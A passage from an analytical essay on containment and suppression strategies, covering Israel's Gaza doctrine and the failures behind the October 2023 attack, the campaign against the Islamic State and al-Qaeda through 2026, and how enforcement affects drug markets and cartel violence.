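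### Civilian deaths and the law

By the counts in the table, the seven operations killed about 4,200 Palestinians and 107 people on the Israeli side. Many of the Palestinian dead were civilians. A UN commission of inquiry put the number of Palestinian civilians killed in the 2014 war at 1,462, about two thirds of that war's Palestinian death toll.

Reiff, drawing on the Israeli sociologist Yagil Levy, explains part of this by a change in Israeli attitudes. Israelis had become less willing to lose soldiers and more willing to use heavy force, so the army relied on firepower that protected its troops at the expense of civilians. By Levy's count, six Palestinian civilians in Gaza died for every Israeli soldier during the uprising that began in 1987, and 86 for every soldier in 2008–09. Managing a threat may strengthen this tendency, because a government that expects to fight the same enemy again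 in two years will find it hard to justify losing many soldiers in any one round.

The legal dispute began before the first of these operations. After Eisenkot's interview in 2008, International Law Observer's *No lessons learned* accused the army of planning to hit civilians and non-military sites indiscriminately. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, argues in *Dahiya Doctrine* (2024) that the doctrine openly rejected compliance with that law. Israel's defenders said that critics had misunderstood the word "disproportionate". The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Did Israel Use “Disproportionate Force” in Gaza* (2008) says that international law doesn't require a state to match the size or range of its enemy's weapons. It also notes that armed groups had fired more than 4,000 rockets at southern Israel since 2001.

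That reply is correct, but it answers only one of the charges. The law of war requires an attacker to aim only at military objectives and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. An army may therefore answer a small rocket with a large bomb on the launch site, but it may not destroy a neighbourhood to punish or deter its residents or their leaders, which is what Eisenkot's critics took him to be threatening.

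A UN fact-finding mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded in 2009 that Israel had designed its campaign to punish and terrorise a civilian population. It also found that Hamas's rocket fire amounted to war crimes. In 2011 Goldstone withdrew the suggestion that Israel had targeted civilians as a matter of policy, but the other three members stood by the report. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, also record the charge that the Israeli army had unofficially adopted a code that put its own soldiers' lives above those of foreign civilians.

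### How the attack succeeded

According to a later analysis by the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, Israeli planners believed before the attack that Israel would get timely warning, that it had deterred Hamas, that it could defend against any Hamas offensive, and that it could defeat Hamas if necessary. These beliefs seemed to support one another. In this view, Hamas was a chronic threat that Israel could live with.

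Israeli officials' belief in deterrence had grown stronger after the war of May 2021. Hamas stayed out of the fighting when Israel attacked Islamic Jihad in August 2022 and May 2023, and officials took its restraint as evidence that the policy worked. By then about 18,000 Gazans had permits to work in Israel, and officials assumed that Hamas would not want to lose the income. But a group preparing a large surprise attack would also have stayed out, to save its fighters and weapons. Foreign Affairs' *Why Israel Slept* (2023) makes the general point that people can see deterrence weakening at the time but recognise its final breakdown only afterwards.

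Israel also relied on a new 65-kilometre barrier, finished in 2021, with cameras, sensors, remotely operated machine guns and an underground wall to block tunnels. The barrier let the army guard the border with fewer soldiers, but it also made the defence depend on equipment that Hamas could study from the other side.

The Israeli army and intelligence services received several warnings. In 2022 Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault on the border, which it code-named Jericho Wall. Officers judged the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023, according to the New York Times, an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a senior officer dismissed her concern. On the night before the attack, Hamas fighters switched on Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Commanders discussed this and other signs in the small hours, decided that Hamas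 was probably holding a drill, and did not put the border on full alert.

At about 6:30 a.m. Hamas launched thousands of rockets, which sent Israeli soldiers into shelters. Drones dropped explosives on the cameras, communications towers and remote-controlled guns. Fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places with explosives and bulldozers, and others crossed on paragliders or by sea. Roughly 5,000 people entered Israel in three waves. They overran the headquarters of the army division responsible for Gaza, so the officers who should have organised the response were fighting for their own lives.

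The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 251 hostages, according to *Israel’s Defense Strategy, Two Years After October 7* (Feldman, 2025). Most of the dead were civilians. Israel had lost 107 lives in its seven operations in Gaza over about 15 years, and Hamas killed eleven times as many people in one day.

The army published its findings in February 2025. Its intelligence branch had seen Hamas as a pragmatic organisation that wanted to govern Gaza and had no interest in a full-scale war. Its planners had prepared for raids by dozens of men at a few points. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published a summary of its inquiry the following month. It admitted mishandling the Hamas plan and also blamed government policy, saying the pursuit of quiet had let Hamas arm itself on a massive scale.

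Both organisations were investigating themselves, and each had reason to spread the blame. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate. The government resisted calls for a state commission of inquiry, the independent body that Israeli law provides for such failures, so nobody with comparable authority had examined ministers' decisions.

### Four explanations of the failure

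Many Israeli strategists concluded that containment was wrong in principle. JISS says it was a "catastrophic misconception" to expect jihadist leaders, who were willing to suffer enormous losses, to weigh costs and benefits as Western officials would. In *The Post-October 7 Security Strategy Driving Israeli Actions*, Meir Ben Shabbat, a former Israeli national security adviser, and the analyst Asher Fredman write that Israel cannot contain groups like Hamas along its borders without compromising its safety.

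But ideology is only part of the answer. Hezbollah is also an Islamist movement committed to Israel's destruction, yet it avoided a major war with Israel for 17 years after 2006. Michael told Bergen that Hamas's leaders were sure their attack would draw in the other fronts and bring about the end of Israel. If he is right, they weighed the consequences but badly misjudged how others would react, which suggests that deterrence can fail even against an enemy who cares about losing if that enemy expects to win.

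Others think Israel was right to use force but used too little of it. Ofer Shelah, a former opposition member of parliament now at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, notes that preventive strikes had been part of Israeli strategy since the 1950s. In *The New Security Strategy*, Shelah (2026) argues that Israel did not launch a preventive strike against Hamas because it saw the group as a partner for keeping Gaza quiet and as a way to weaken the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank.

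The table gives reason to doubt that harsher operations alone would have helped. The 2014 war was by far the longest and deadliest, yet Hamas used the gap that followed, the longest between its wars with Israel, to rearm. To prevent this, Israel would have had to keep attacking during the quiet, which is suppression and takes far more resources than mowing.

Shelah mainly blames failures of warning and border defence. He argues that Israel didn't carry out its traditional strategy of deterrence, early warning and decisive victory, so the strategy itself didn't fail. Attackers outnumbered defenders along the Gaza border by eight to one, and the defence performed badly once the assault began. He compares this with October 1973, when 100 Israeli tanks faced 600 Syrian ones on the Golan Heights despite plenty of warning. In INSS's *Israel's National Security Concept*, Shimon Arad similarly argues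 that the principles were adequate for dealing with the attack, but that politicians and generals applied them badly and the government exercised too little control over the army's plans.

Stronger border defences would probably have limited the attack to a serious raid, so weak defence is the best explanation of the death toll. But it doesn't explain why there were thousands of trained men on the other side of the fence. Shelah also gives a reason to doubt that the doctrine can be separated from its execution. He writes that in the decade before the attack, the whole intelligence community became absorbed in finding targets for "mowing the lawn" and for covert strikes, and lost the skills to notice changes in the enemy. If he is right, the doctrine itself contributed to the intelligence failure.

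The planners' four beliefs therefore depended on one another, so one mistaken belief disabled the other protections. Because officers thought they had deterred Hamas, they explained away the warnings, and because they expected a warning, they kept few soldiers at the fence. The Carnegie Endowment notes that missile defence, which did not depend on reading Hamas's intentions, performed spectacularly well against the more than 11,000 rockets and missiles that followed.

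Other critics say Israel lacked a political aim. Ami Ayalon, who headed Shin Bet in the late 1990s, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that Hamas was an ideology as well as a military force, and that it had won support because Gazans saw it as the only organisation fighting to end the occupation. Dekel (2023), in *The Israel-Hamas War*, complained six weeks into the war that the government still had no political aim for the fighting. He proposed a technocratic administration for Gaza with help from Arab states and the Palestinian Authority.

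No one can say whether a serious political effort would have prevented the attack, because Israel did not try one in those years. Hamas rejected a two-state settlement, and the Carnegie Endowment concedes that a permanent settlement remains out of reach for the foreseeable future. Israel did, however, make a political choice to preserve Hamas's rule in order to keep the Palestinians divided, which protected the organisation that its army was supposed to be weakening.

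### What Inbar and Shamir wrote afterwards

Shamir stopped supporting limited rounds of fighting within weeks of the attack. In the BESA Center's *The End of Mowing the Grass* (2023), he wrote that mowing had been sufficient at an earlier stage of the conflict but that Israel now had to dismantle Hamas's rule and destroy its military capabilities. Otherwise, he argued, residents would not return to the border towns, and Israel's other enemies would see that such an attack could succeed.

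In 2014 he and Inbar had written that the army could not achieve this. Shamir still thought Hamas was "likely impossible to completely eradicate" as a movement, but he now thought Israel should accept greater sacrifices in fighting it, much as Americans became willing to accept more after the attacks of September 2001. He also kept much of the old theory, writing that Israel could not force all its enemies to stop fighting, that deterrence would remain its central principle, and that the aim was still to lengthen the intervals between wars.

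Inbar moved further, writing in March 2025, in a passage that Shelah quotes, that reliance on deterrence, early warning and restraint had failed. He called for pre-emptive strikes, stronger defences, and larger standing and reserve forces. By February 2026 he had co-written a proposal for an Israeli foreign legion to relieve the army's shortage of soldiers.

### Prevention, buffer zones and wars further afield

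The Israeli government announced that it would eliminate Hamas as a military and governing force. Little more than a month later, the death toll in Gaza had passed 12,000, including at least 5,000 children, according to Crisis Group. By the ceasefire of October 2025, the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 67,000 deaths, without separating civilians from fighters.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, his former defence minister Yoav Gallant and a Hamas commander over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects the warrants and the commission's conclusion, and the International Court of Justice has not yet ruled on South Africa's genocide case against Israel. Brown (2026), in *Rubble is Israel’s Doctrine,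 Not a Case of Improvisation*, holds Hamas responsible for the attack and for exposing Palestinians to the consequences, but argues that this does not excuse intentional destruction and forced population movements.

The new Israeli approach has three main parts. Israel attacks enemy capabilities as they form, without waiting for an imminent threat. It keeps troops in buffer zones in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria. It has also attacked Iran directly. The chief of staff, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, promised in January 2026 that "there will be no more containment", according to *Zamir* (2026), a Times of Israel report. In July he described a strategy of removing threats in advance and creating demilitarised zones in enemy territory. No government has formally adopted this strategy. Jewish Journal's *Rethinking Israel's Security* discusses a paper by the strategist Eviatar Matania, who says Israel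 has changed its behaviour without officially changing its principles.

The approach at first seemed to succeed in Lebanon. Israel killed much of Hezbollah's leadership in the autumn of 2024, and a ceasefire followed in November. JISS counted hundreds of Israeli strikes on emerging Hezbollah targets in the months after the ceasefire. According to Shelah, Hezbollah did not retaliate for almost a year and a half.

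Israel had meanwhile fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 it attacked Iran again, this time with the United States, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By Shelah's account, Hezbollah responded weakly, and Israel used the response as an opening for a new campaign in southern Lebanon. According to +972 Magazine's *The beginning of the end of Israel’s ‘permanent security’ doctrine* (2026), about 100 Israeli air strikes killed 300 people in Lebanon on 8 April, as a ceasefire between the United States and Iran took effect. Israel's defence minister had already said that 600,000 residents of southern Lebanon would not be allowed to return when the war ended.

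Netanyahu promised total victory, but Iran's government survived, Hezbollah kept fighting, and Hamas went on ruling part of Gaza. Rob Geist Pinfold argues in *Israel never stopped mowing the grass* (New Statesman, April 2026) that Israel fell short because it raised the frequency and intensity of its operations but kept the old method. It destroyed Hamas cells, left, and found Hamas again among the population, since it refused to build or accept any alternative government. When he wrote, Israeli forces held more than half of Gaza's territory, but Hamas controlled the rest, where more than 90% of the people lived.

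Brown, a political scientist, disagrees about how new this is. Earlier Israeli leaders, he writes, often hoped that force would eventually lead to treaties, as it did with Egypt and Jordan, whereas war itself has now become the arrangement. On Gaza, Geist Pinfold's argument is stronger, since Inbar and Shamir had already ruled out a settlement with Hamas in 2014. But the method has changed more than his title suggests. Mowing meant degrading the enemy periodically, with years of restraint in between. Israel now keeps permanent garrisons and strikes anything that Hamas or Hezbollah rebuilds, which combines suppression with territorial containment. Israel's leaders speak of defeating these enemies, but their current approach requires continuous effort to hold them down.

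### Shelah's critique of the new strategy

Those running costs are central to Shelah's August 2026 paper. The army relies on reservists, who used to train for about a month a year and now serve about 100 days. A reservist costs the state more than five times as much as a regular soldier, before counting the work he would otherwise be doing. Israel spent about 7.3% of its national income on defence in 2025 and expected to spend more than 8% in 2026. An Israeli economic institute that Shelah cites estimated that spending would have to fall to 5.5% for the economy to grow by 3.5% a year again, even if Israel fought Iran twice more in the coming decade. Zamir warned ministers in March 2026 that the army could "collapse in on itself".

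Shelah also objects that the strategy has no stopping point. If warning always fails and isolation is permanent, every enemy capability becomes a reason for war. A buffer zone needs troops to guard it, and some influential Israelis also want settlements there, which would need their own buffer. He thinks the strategy also drives away Israel's allies. Many Democrats in Congress want to end American military aid, worth $3.8 billion a year, and part of the Republican base accuses Israel of dragging the United States into the Iran war.

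His alternative goes back to David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, who did not believe force could end the conflict either. Ben-Gurion wanted short wars with clear battlefield victories, followed by political arrangements that would keep the peace long enough for the country to grow stronger. Shelah argues that deterrence alone has never done this. Less than a year after its overwhelming victory in 1967, Israel was fighting again on the Egyptian and Jordanian fronts. He considers the Lebanese ceasefire of November 2024 a good example of such an arrangement, because Hezbollah was restrained by the Lebanese government, Syria's change of regime and Iran's weakness as well as by the damage it had suffered.

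Shelah's example is less clear than he suggests. Hezbollah had just lost its leader and many of its commanders, and Israel kept bombing it throughout the ceasefire, so the arrangement's contribution to the quiet can't be separated from theirs. His strategy would also depend on intelligence officers recognising the next attack in time and on commanders believing them, though Israel has failed to act on warnings twice, fifty years apart.

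## Pressure on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda after they lost territory

The United States and its partners kept up continuous operations against the Islamic State after it lost its last territory. More than three years later, in 2022, US Central Command counted 313 operations against the group in Iraq and Syria, about six a week, and no one had set a date for them to end. Israel, by contrast, fought seven short operations in Gaza in fifteen years and mostly held back in between.

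This kind of suppression combines raids and air strikes to remove fighters and commanders, prisons to keep captured fighters from rejoining, and sanctions that freeze accounts and ban sending the group money or arms. Partner forces carry out most ground operations. In Syria these were the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), who say they lost about 11,000 fighters in the war against the group, and in Iraq they are the national army and the Kurdish Peshmerga. In the regrowth equation, raids and arrests raise the removal rate, while sanctions are meant to lower the growth rate.

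Steady pressure has an advantage over occasional operations because the phones, documents and prisoners taken in one raid can lead to the next only while the information is fresh. A group under constant pursuit also finds it hard to gather people for training, whereas Hamas was able to train within view of Israeli cameras. But the defender needs someone on the ground every day. For several years Washington officially kept only about 900 troops in Syria and 2,500 in Iraq, because the SDF and the Iraqis did the rest of the work. The campaign therefore depended on partners whose politics the United States did not control.

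### The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria

The Syrian Democratic Forces captured the Islamic State's last village, Baghuz in eastern Syria, in March 2019. The most widely used figures on what survived of the group come from the UN Monitoring Team, a small panel of experts that reports every six months to the Security Council's sanctions committee on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

| Date of UN estimate | Islamic State strength in Iraq and Syria |
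|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 14,000–18,000 militants |
| Mid-2020 | more than 10,000 fighters |
| Mid-2022 | 6,000–10,000 fighters |
| First half of 2023 | 5,000–7,000 members, most of them fighters |
| Early 2024 | 3,000–5,000 fighters |
| Mid-2024 | 1,500–3,000 fighters |
| Late 2025 | about 3,000 fighters, most of them in Syria |
| Mid-2026 | up to 3,000 fighters in Syria, low hundreds in Iraq |

The panel relies on what governments tell it, and governments often disagree. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) shows that they disagreed even about who led the Islamic State. The estimates also mix fighters with other members. Still, the fall between 2019 and 2024 is far too large to be explained by counting problems. The trend since then is unclear, because the figures fit either growth from 2,000 to 3,000 or a constant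 3,000.

Attack counts are harder to compare. Central Command reported that the group claimed 153 attacks in Iraq and Syria in the first half of 2024, more than in the whole of 2023. The UN panel attributed to the group at least 129 attacks in Syria alone between June and November 2025. But the panel noted that the group deliberately left many attacks unclaimed, so counts of claimed and attributed attacks measure different things. The trend is clearer in Iraq, where attacks were at a record low in 2025.

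Fewer attacks do not always mean a weaker group. In 2023 UN experts thought the Islamic State was deliberately holding back attacks to recruit and reorganise, according to TRT World's *Daesh still recruiting children, resurgence risks persist*. The case that the group has weakened is stronger in Iraq, where there is evidence besides the fall in attacks. It failed to attack the parliamentary elections of November 2025, and it had lost four of its nine provincial leaders and five of its seven branch heads there.

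Rebels overthrew Syrian President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch but had broken with al-Qaeda and fought the Islamic State. His government joined the coalition against the Islamic State in November 2025. The UN panel credited his government with arresting at least 278 suspects, breaking up 23 cells and disrupting 45 planned attacks.

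The Islamic State also gained anti-tank missiles, artillery and mortars when the old army collapsed. Its fighters moved out of the central desert, set up networks in every Syrian province and infiltrated the new security forces. On 13 December 2025, a recent recruit to those forces who reportedly had links to the group killed two American soldiers and an American civilian near Palmyra.

In response, US and Jordanian aircraft struck at least 70 targets on 19 December, according to *UN official warns of rising ISIS attacks worldwide* (Massoud, 2026). By mid-February, US Central Command had struck more than 100 targets and killed or captured 50 fighters, according to the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). On 21 February, the group's spokesman announced a new phase of operations against the Syrian government. Attacks rose briefly, then fell sharply from about the start of April.

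The new government also reported arresting 620 Islamic State members between December 2024 and January 2026. If all of them were fighters, the group lost about a fifth of its 3,000 members in about a year, but the UN estimate did not fall. The group may have replaced most of those it lost, as a suppressed group at its settling point would, or many of those arrested may have been supporters whom the estimate never included. The estimate is also too rough to show a loss of a few hundred people.

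### Prisons and camps

The campaign left the problem of detention unresolved. After 2019 the SDF held thousands of captured fighters in makeshift prisons and tens of thousands of women and children in camps. The largest camp, al-Hol, had more than 70,000 residents at its peak in 2019 (Massoud 2026, *Iraq deserves credit for bringing citizens home from Syrian camps*). Most governments were reluctant to take their citizens back. Iraq was the main exception and eventually repatriated more than 21,000 people.

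By December 2025 al-Hol and a smaller camp, Roj, still held more than 25,740 people from about 60 countries, more than 60% of them children. The United Nations' *Twenty-second report of the Secretary-General on the threat posed by ISIL (Da'esh)* (2026) describes most of these children as unlawfully detained, without trial or judicial review. It also records enforced disappearances, sexual exploitation and shortages of food and water. The camps punished many people who had done nothing wrong, and they supplied the Islamic State with recruits. One government told UN experts in 2023 that the Islamic State was running its programme for training children inside al-Hol.

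The Islamic State treated the prisons as a reserve of fighters. In January 2022 it attacked the Ghwayran prison in Hasakah, and the battle lasted more than a week and killed about 500 people. Guards thwarted another escape attempt there in November 2025. The group's predecessor had already freed hundreds of prisoners from Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison in July 2013, a year before the group captured Mosul.

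The arrangement ended within weeks in early 2026. The SDF and the new government had quarrelled for months over a plan to merge the SDF into the state. In January government troops took over much of the north-east, and the Kurdish-led guards withdrew from al-Hol and from prisons. The transfer of detainees to Iraq began as an emergency measure. More than 5,700 had arrived by the time of the UN Secretary-General's July report, but the fate of about 3,000 others was unclear, according to *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council.

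Al-Hol closed on 22 February. UN officials could not account for 15,000 to 20,000 of its former residents. The Secretary-General's report assessed that most had gone to the Idlib area in the north-west and that more than 1,000 had joined the Islamic State or other armed groups.

The SDF's prisons had held nearly 9,000 men, about three times as many as were still fighting for the Islamic State. If a third of the 3,000 missing prisoners rejoined, the group in Syria would grow by about a third, which might otherwise take years. As in El Salvador, detention removes fighters only for as long as someone guards them. But El Salvador controls its own prisons, while the coalition had left its prisoners with a militia that no foreign government recognised as a state.

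Moving the prisoners to Iraq put them under a stronger government, and Arab News' *Closure of Al-Hol camp in Syria raises concerns* (2026) cites a British reference to about 6,000 detainees facing justice there. But Iraqi courts have a record of short terrorism trials and death sentences, and Iraqi prisons have helped to build jihadist organisations before. According to the UN Security Council panel, the Islamic State was still trying to recruit inmates in Syria and Iraq in late 2025 so that it could use them after their release.

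### The American troop presence in late 2026

The United States ended its mission in Iraq on 30 September 2026. The last US troops there were at Erbil, in the Kurdish region. The Pentagon called the Islamic State defeated as an organised military threat and said it expected Iraqi forces to keep the remnants suppressed, according to CBS News' *U.S. military declares end of anti-ISIS Operation Inherent Resolve in Iraq* (2026). US troops had left Syria earlier in the year.

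The United States is still campaigning against the Islamic State, but the governments in Baghdad and Damascus have taken over the daily work of suppressing it. DawatMedia24 reports that the anti-Islamic State task force now has its headquarters in Jordan and continues its mission in Syria alongside the Syrian government. US forces elsewhere in the region can still carry out strikes.

General Kurilla warned of an Islamic State recovery within two years of a US withdrawal. If he was right, the signs should appear by 2028. Since he spoke, however, Syria has gained a government that fights the group over most of the country. The drop in attacks since April is encouraging, although six months is too short to show much. In October 2026, nine years after the SDF took Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, the Kurdish-run agency ANHA reported in *Nine Years after Raqqa’s liberation, questions remain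 over ISIS’s return* (2026) that attacks and security operations against the group's members were continuing.

### Al-Qaeda's isolated centre and growing branches

Al-Qaeda lost its refuge in Afghanistan in 2001, and American forces killed bin Laden in 2011 and his successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in 2022. The group has never publicly named a new leader. UN monitors regard Sayf al-Adl, an Egyptian veteran, as the leader in practice, and describe the senior leadership as cohesive but isolated, with discontent among ordinary members. Al-Qaeda still wants to carry out spectacular attacks abroad. By August 2026 the monitors were unsure whether it could, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a summary of their findings.

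The Taliban, who returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, shelter al-Qaeda again. They deny that any terrorist groups operate in the country, but no government that reported to the UN panel believed them.

Al-Qaeda's branches are much stronger than its centre. JNIM, its coalition in the Sahel, fights mainly in Mali and Burkina Faso. In September 2025 it began blockading Mali's capital, Bamako, and destroyed hundreds of fuel tankers. It collected a ransom of about $50 million for a kidnapped member of a Gulf royal family. In April 2026 it launched an offensive with Tuareg separatists, retook the northern town of Kidal and killed the defence minister with a suicide car bomb, according to BolNews' *UN Report*.

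In 2025, al-Shabaab regained ground in central Somalia, although African Union and Somali troops held key towns near the capital. The UN panel considers al-Shabaab the only al-Qaeda branch richer than JNIM. The Yemeni branch has 2,000 to 3,000 fighters, and the panel thought it posed a growing threat abroad.

Branches can also help fund al-Qaeda's leadership. *The UN Monitoring Team’s latest report* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says the UN team's August report traced money from the JNIM ransom to al-Qaeda's senior leaders. If so, years of pressure on those leaders did not stop them from receiving money from a branch thousands of kilometres away.

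Sanctions have done little about this kind of money. Both networks live mainly on local taxes, extortion and ransoms, much of it in cash, which a freeze on bank accounts cannot reach. The UN list is also out of date. In February 2026 France complained that the sanctions committee had added one name in three years. Al-Qaeda's de facto leader was on the list, but two successive deputy leaders of the Islamic State were not when the panel described them in its report that month. One was already dead, and Nigerian and American forces killed the other in May. Sanctions can still make it harder for banks and arms dealers to serve a group, but banks and dealers have little to check against when the list omits the group's senior commanders.

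### Whether pressure moved the threat to Africa

About two thirds of the fighters in the Islamic State and al-Qaeda networks are now in Africa, according to the August 2026 UN report as FDD summarises it. In 2014 the Islamic State's strength was overwhelmingly in Iraq and Syria. The UN experts' July 2025 report attributed the group's turn towards Africa partly to its losses in the Middle East, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*.

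There is evidence that pressure on the Islamic State in one place has shifted some of its activity to others. After coalition forces killed the group's deputy leader in Iraq in March 2025, a Nigerian, Abu Bakr al-Mainuki, took a more prominent role in its global leadership. That August, Iraqi authorities broke up a network that was sending money and fighters to West Africa. When Somali forces attacked the group's branch in the northern region of Puntland and reduced it to 200 to 300 fighters, some of its Arab members crossed to Yemen.

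But the share of fighters in Africa is a poor measure of how far the threat moved. If a movement with 10,000 fighters in Africa and 10,000 elsewhere loses half of those elsewhere and gains nobody in Africa, Africa's share still rises from half to two thirds. Some of the apparent shift must come from the collapse in Iraq and Syria.

Most of the African growth also has local causes. The Islamic State's largest African branch began as Boko Haram, which had fought the Nigerian government for years before it pledged allegiance in 2015. JNIM belongs to al-Qaeda, which did not run the caliphate that fell in 2019, and jihadists had already seized northern Mali in 2012. Soldiers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 and expelled French troops, and American forces left Niger in 2024. The UN panel found that few foreign fighters travelled in large groups, and that no single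 conflict attracted most of them. JNIM and the Islamic State's Sahel branch also fight each other over territory, which a movement redeploying its forces would be unlikely to do.

Falling foreign pressure better explains the groups' growth in the Sahel, but only in part, because JNIM also expanded while thousands of French soldiers were hunting its leaders. Pressure in the Middle East probably moved leaders, prestige and some money to Africa, where the branches would have grown in any case. The policy may have harmed Africa mainly by diverting attention, if governments treated the shrinking group in Syria as the main threat while conditions in the Sahel worsened.

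Suppression did not always displace the threat. In Iraq, Egypt, Tunisia and the southern Philippines, the groups have weakened and no obvious local replacement has emerged. In Somalia, al-Shabaab recovered in the centre while the Islamic State shrank in the north, but the two are rivals, so the threat probably did not shift from one to the other.

### What the pressure achieved

Defenders of this pressure can point to results that few people expected in 2015. The Islamic State has not ruled a large territory in Iraq or Syria since 2019. In November 2015 it sent a team from Syria that killed 130 people in Paris, and there has been no comparable directed attack in Western Europe or North America for years. UN monitors found that plots there were mostly crude and that most plotters acted alone or had little contact with groups overseas.

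Attacks inspired by the two networks continued. A man who had pledged support to the Islamic State drove into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 and killed 14 people, the deadliest attack linked to either network in the United States since 2016, according to the Morning Star. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Sydney's Bondi beach. Police had reason to believe that followers, rather than a command in Syria, were behind both attacks, and raids on desert hideouts could not have stopped either one.

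Suppression explains only part of the drop in directed attacks, and how large a part is uncertain. A conventional war to retake cities ended the caliphate in 2019, which took away the place where the Islamic State could train attackers and give them papers. European border checks and police work also improved. Suppression probably kept the group from regaining such a base.

Coalition raids in Syria hardly affected ISIL-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. It killed nearly 100 people in the Iranian city of Kerman in January 2024 and about 145 at a Moscow concert hall two months later. Despite heavy pressure from the Taliban, it was rebuilding its capacity for occasional mass-casualty attacks in 2026. The premise that a suppressed adversary's worst attack is tolerable holds better for the Islamic State in Syria than for the network as a whole.

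Critics say that the campaign only postponed the problem. It left thousands of prisoners without trial, a generation of children in camps, and a partner force that lost control of the north-east within weeks. Al-Qaeda has been under pressure for longer than the Islamic State, but has branches that govern territory and besiege a capital. Anadolu's *UN warns ISIS remains 'resilient,' adapting to new technologies* quotes a UN official saying in August 2026 that the threat "has dispersed and adapted across contexts". The Secretary-General's report she was discussing was a little more hopeful, saying that the threat had waned in some places.

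Postponement still has value. Iraq used the years between 2019 and 2026 to rebuild its forces, repatriate most of its citizens from the camps and reach the point where it could take over. But in the same seven years, no courts were set up for the prisoners held by the SDF and few of them returned to their home countries, so the problem was nearly as large when the guards left as when they arrived.

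### Letting jihadist governments fail

Some analysts thought the United States should have relied more on containment and less on suppression. Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, argued this in *Let Them Rot* (2015), when the Islamic State still ruled Mosul and Raqqa. He expected it to govern badly, run short of money and quarrel internally. If outsiders contained it while this happened, he argued, its failure would discredit the idea of the caliphate, whereas if they destroyed it, its supporters could blame foreign armies and try again.

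*Fight or Flight* (2017), an article by Daniel Byman and the scholar of jihadism Will McCants, examined how to avoid a forever war against jihadists. The United States kept driving jihadist groups out of territory that no one could govern afterwards, so the groups returned and Washington had to intervene again. Byman and McCants wanted the United States to choose more carefully where it fought, and to consider containing or deterring a jihadist government that was not planning attacks abroad.

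The obvious objection to containing the Islamic State is that it massacred and enslaved Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, and prepared the Paris attacks from territory it ruled. Waiting for it to decay from within would have left millions of people under its rule for an unknown number of years. The group also did not meet Byman and McCants's own condition for containment, because it was attacking abroad.

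Their argument fits al-Sharaa's movement, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, better. It grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch and governed much of Idlib province for years. The United States killed al-Qaeda loyalists there but never tried to overthrow the local government. By late 2025 al-Sharaa was president of Syria, which had joined the coalition against the Islamic State. The UN took the movement off its sanctions list in February 2026. The outcome is still uncertain, because up to 1,000 fighters loyal to al-Qaeda remain in the country and the new army has taken in thousands of foreign jihadists whose loyalty some governments doubt.

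Afghanistan is less encouraging. The Taliban fight the Islamic State's branch there, as any government would fight a rival, but they also shelter al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. They have more to lose now that they are in power, but this has not made them give up these allies.

Mali may be the next country to face the choice. UN monitors judged in early 2026 that JNIM could not occupy Bamako and was trying to force the government to negotiate. If JNIM governed northern Mali and attacked nobody abroad, it might become another Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham. But Israeli officials had similar hopes for Hamas before it attacked Israel in October 2023.

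## Containing criminal markets and steering gangs away from violence

The trade in illegal drugs has outlasted every organisation that has dominated it. After Colombian police killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993, smaller and less violent cartels took over the trade. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing (2016) writes in *Bribes and Bullets* that eliminating one cartel merely leaves more of the market to its competitors. Some police forces and criminologists have therefore stopped trying to end the trade and instead try to make its most violent forms unprofitable.

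### Why arrests leave the market standing

A drug market replaces its losses more easily than a militant group does, because customers keep paying whoever supplies them. When police arrest a dealer, anyone who wants the money can take the dealer's place. In the regrowth equation, arrests raise the removal rate but don't change the ceiling on the number of dealers, which demand for drugs largely sets.

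How quickly a gang fills a vacancy depends on what else its recruits could earn. *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2019) found that cocaine trafficking and violence rose where Mexican factories lost jobs to Chinese competition, particularly where international trafficking organisations already operated.

Enforcement can also raise the revenue of traffickers it misses. Suppose a city's users buy 1,000 kilograms of cocaine a year at $50,000 a kilogram, so traffickers take in $50 million. Seizures then cut the supply to 900 kilograms. Many users are addicted and would cut back little, so the price might have to rise by 30%, to $65,000, before demand falls to 900 kilograms. Traffickers would then take in $58.5 million. Economists call such demand inelastic, because sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

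*The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) links revenue to profits and profits to violence. In its model, cartels fight over smuggling routes and divide them in proportion to what each spends on weapons and gunmen. They can keep the peace if they expect to deal with one another for a long time. For example, if two cartels share profits of 100 a year, each earns 50 in peacetime. A cartel that launches a surprise attack earns nearly 100 for one year, but open war follows, and each then earns 25 a year after paying its gunmen. The attacker gains nearly 50 once and loses 25 in every later year, so a boss who cares enough about future profits will not attack.

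If seizures doubled profits, all of these sums would double and the patient boss would make the same choice, so peace can survive a rise in profits. But when bosses are too impatient for full peace, as they may become if the government is hunting them, they can only limit the fighting, and higher profits make it worse. Castillo and Kronick find that seizures reduce violence only when demand is elastic enough that the seizures cut profits.

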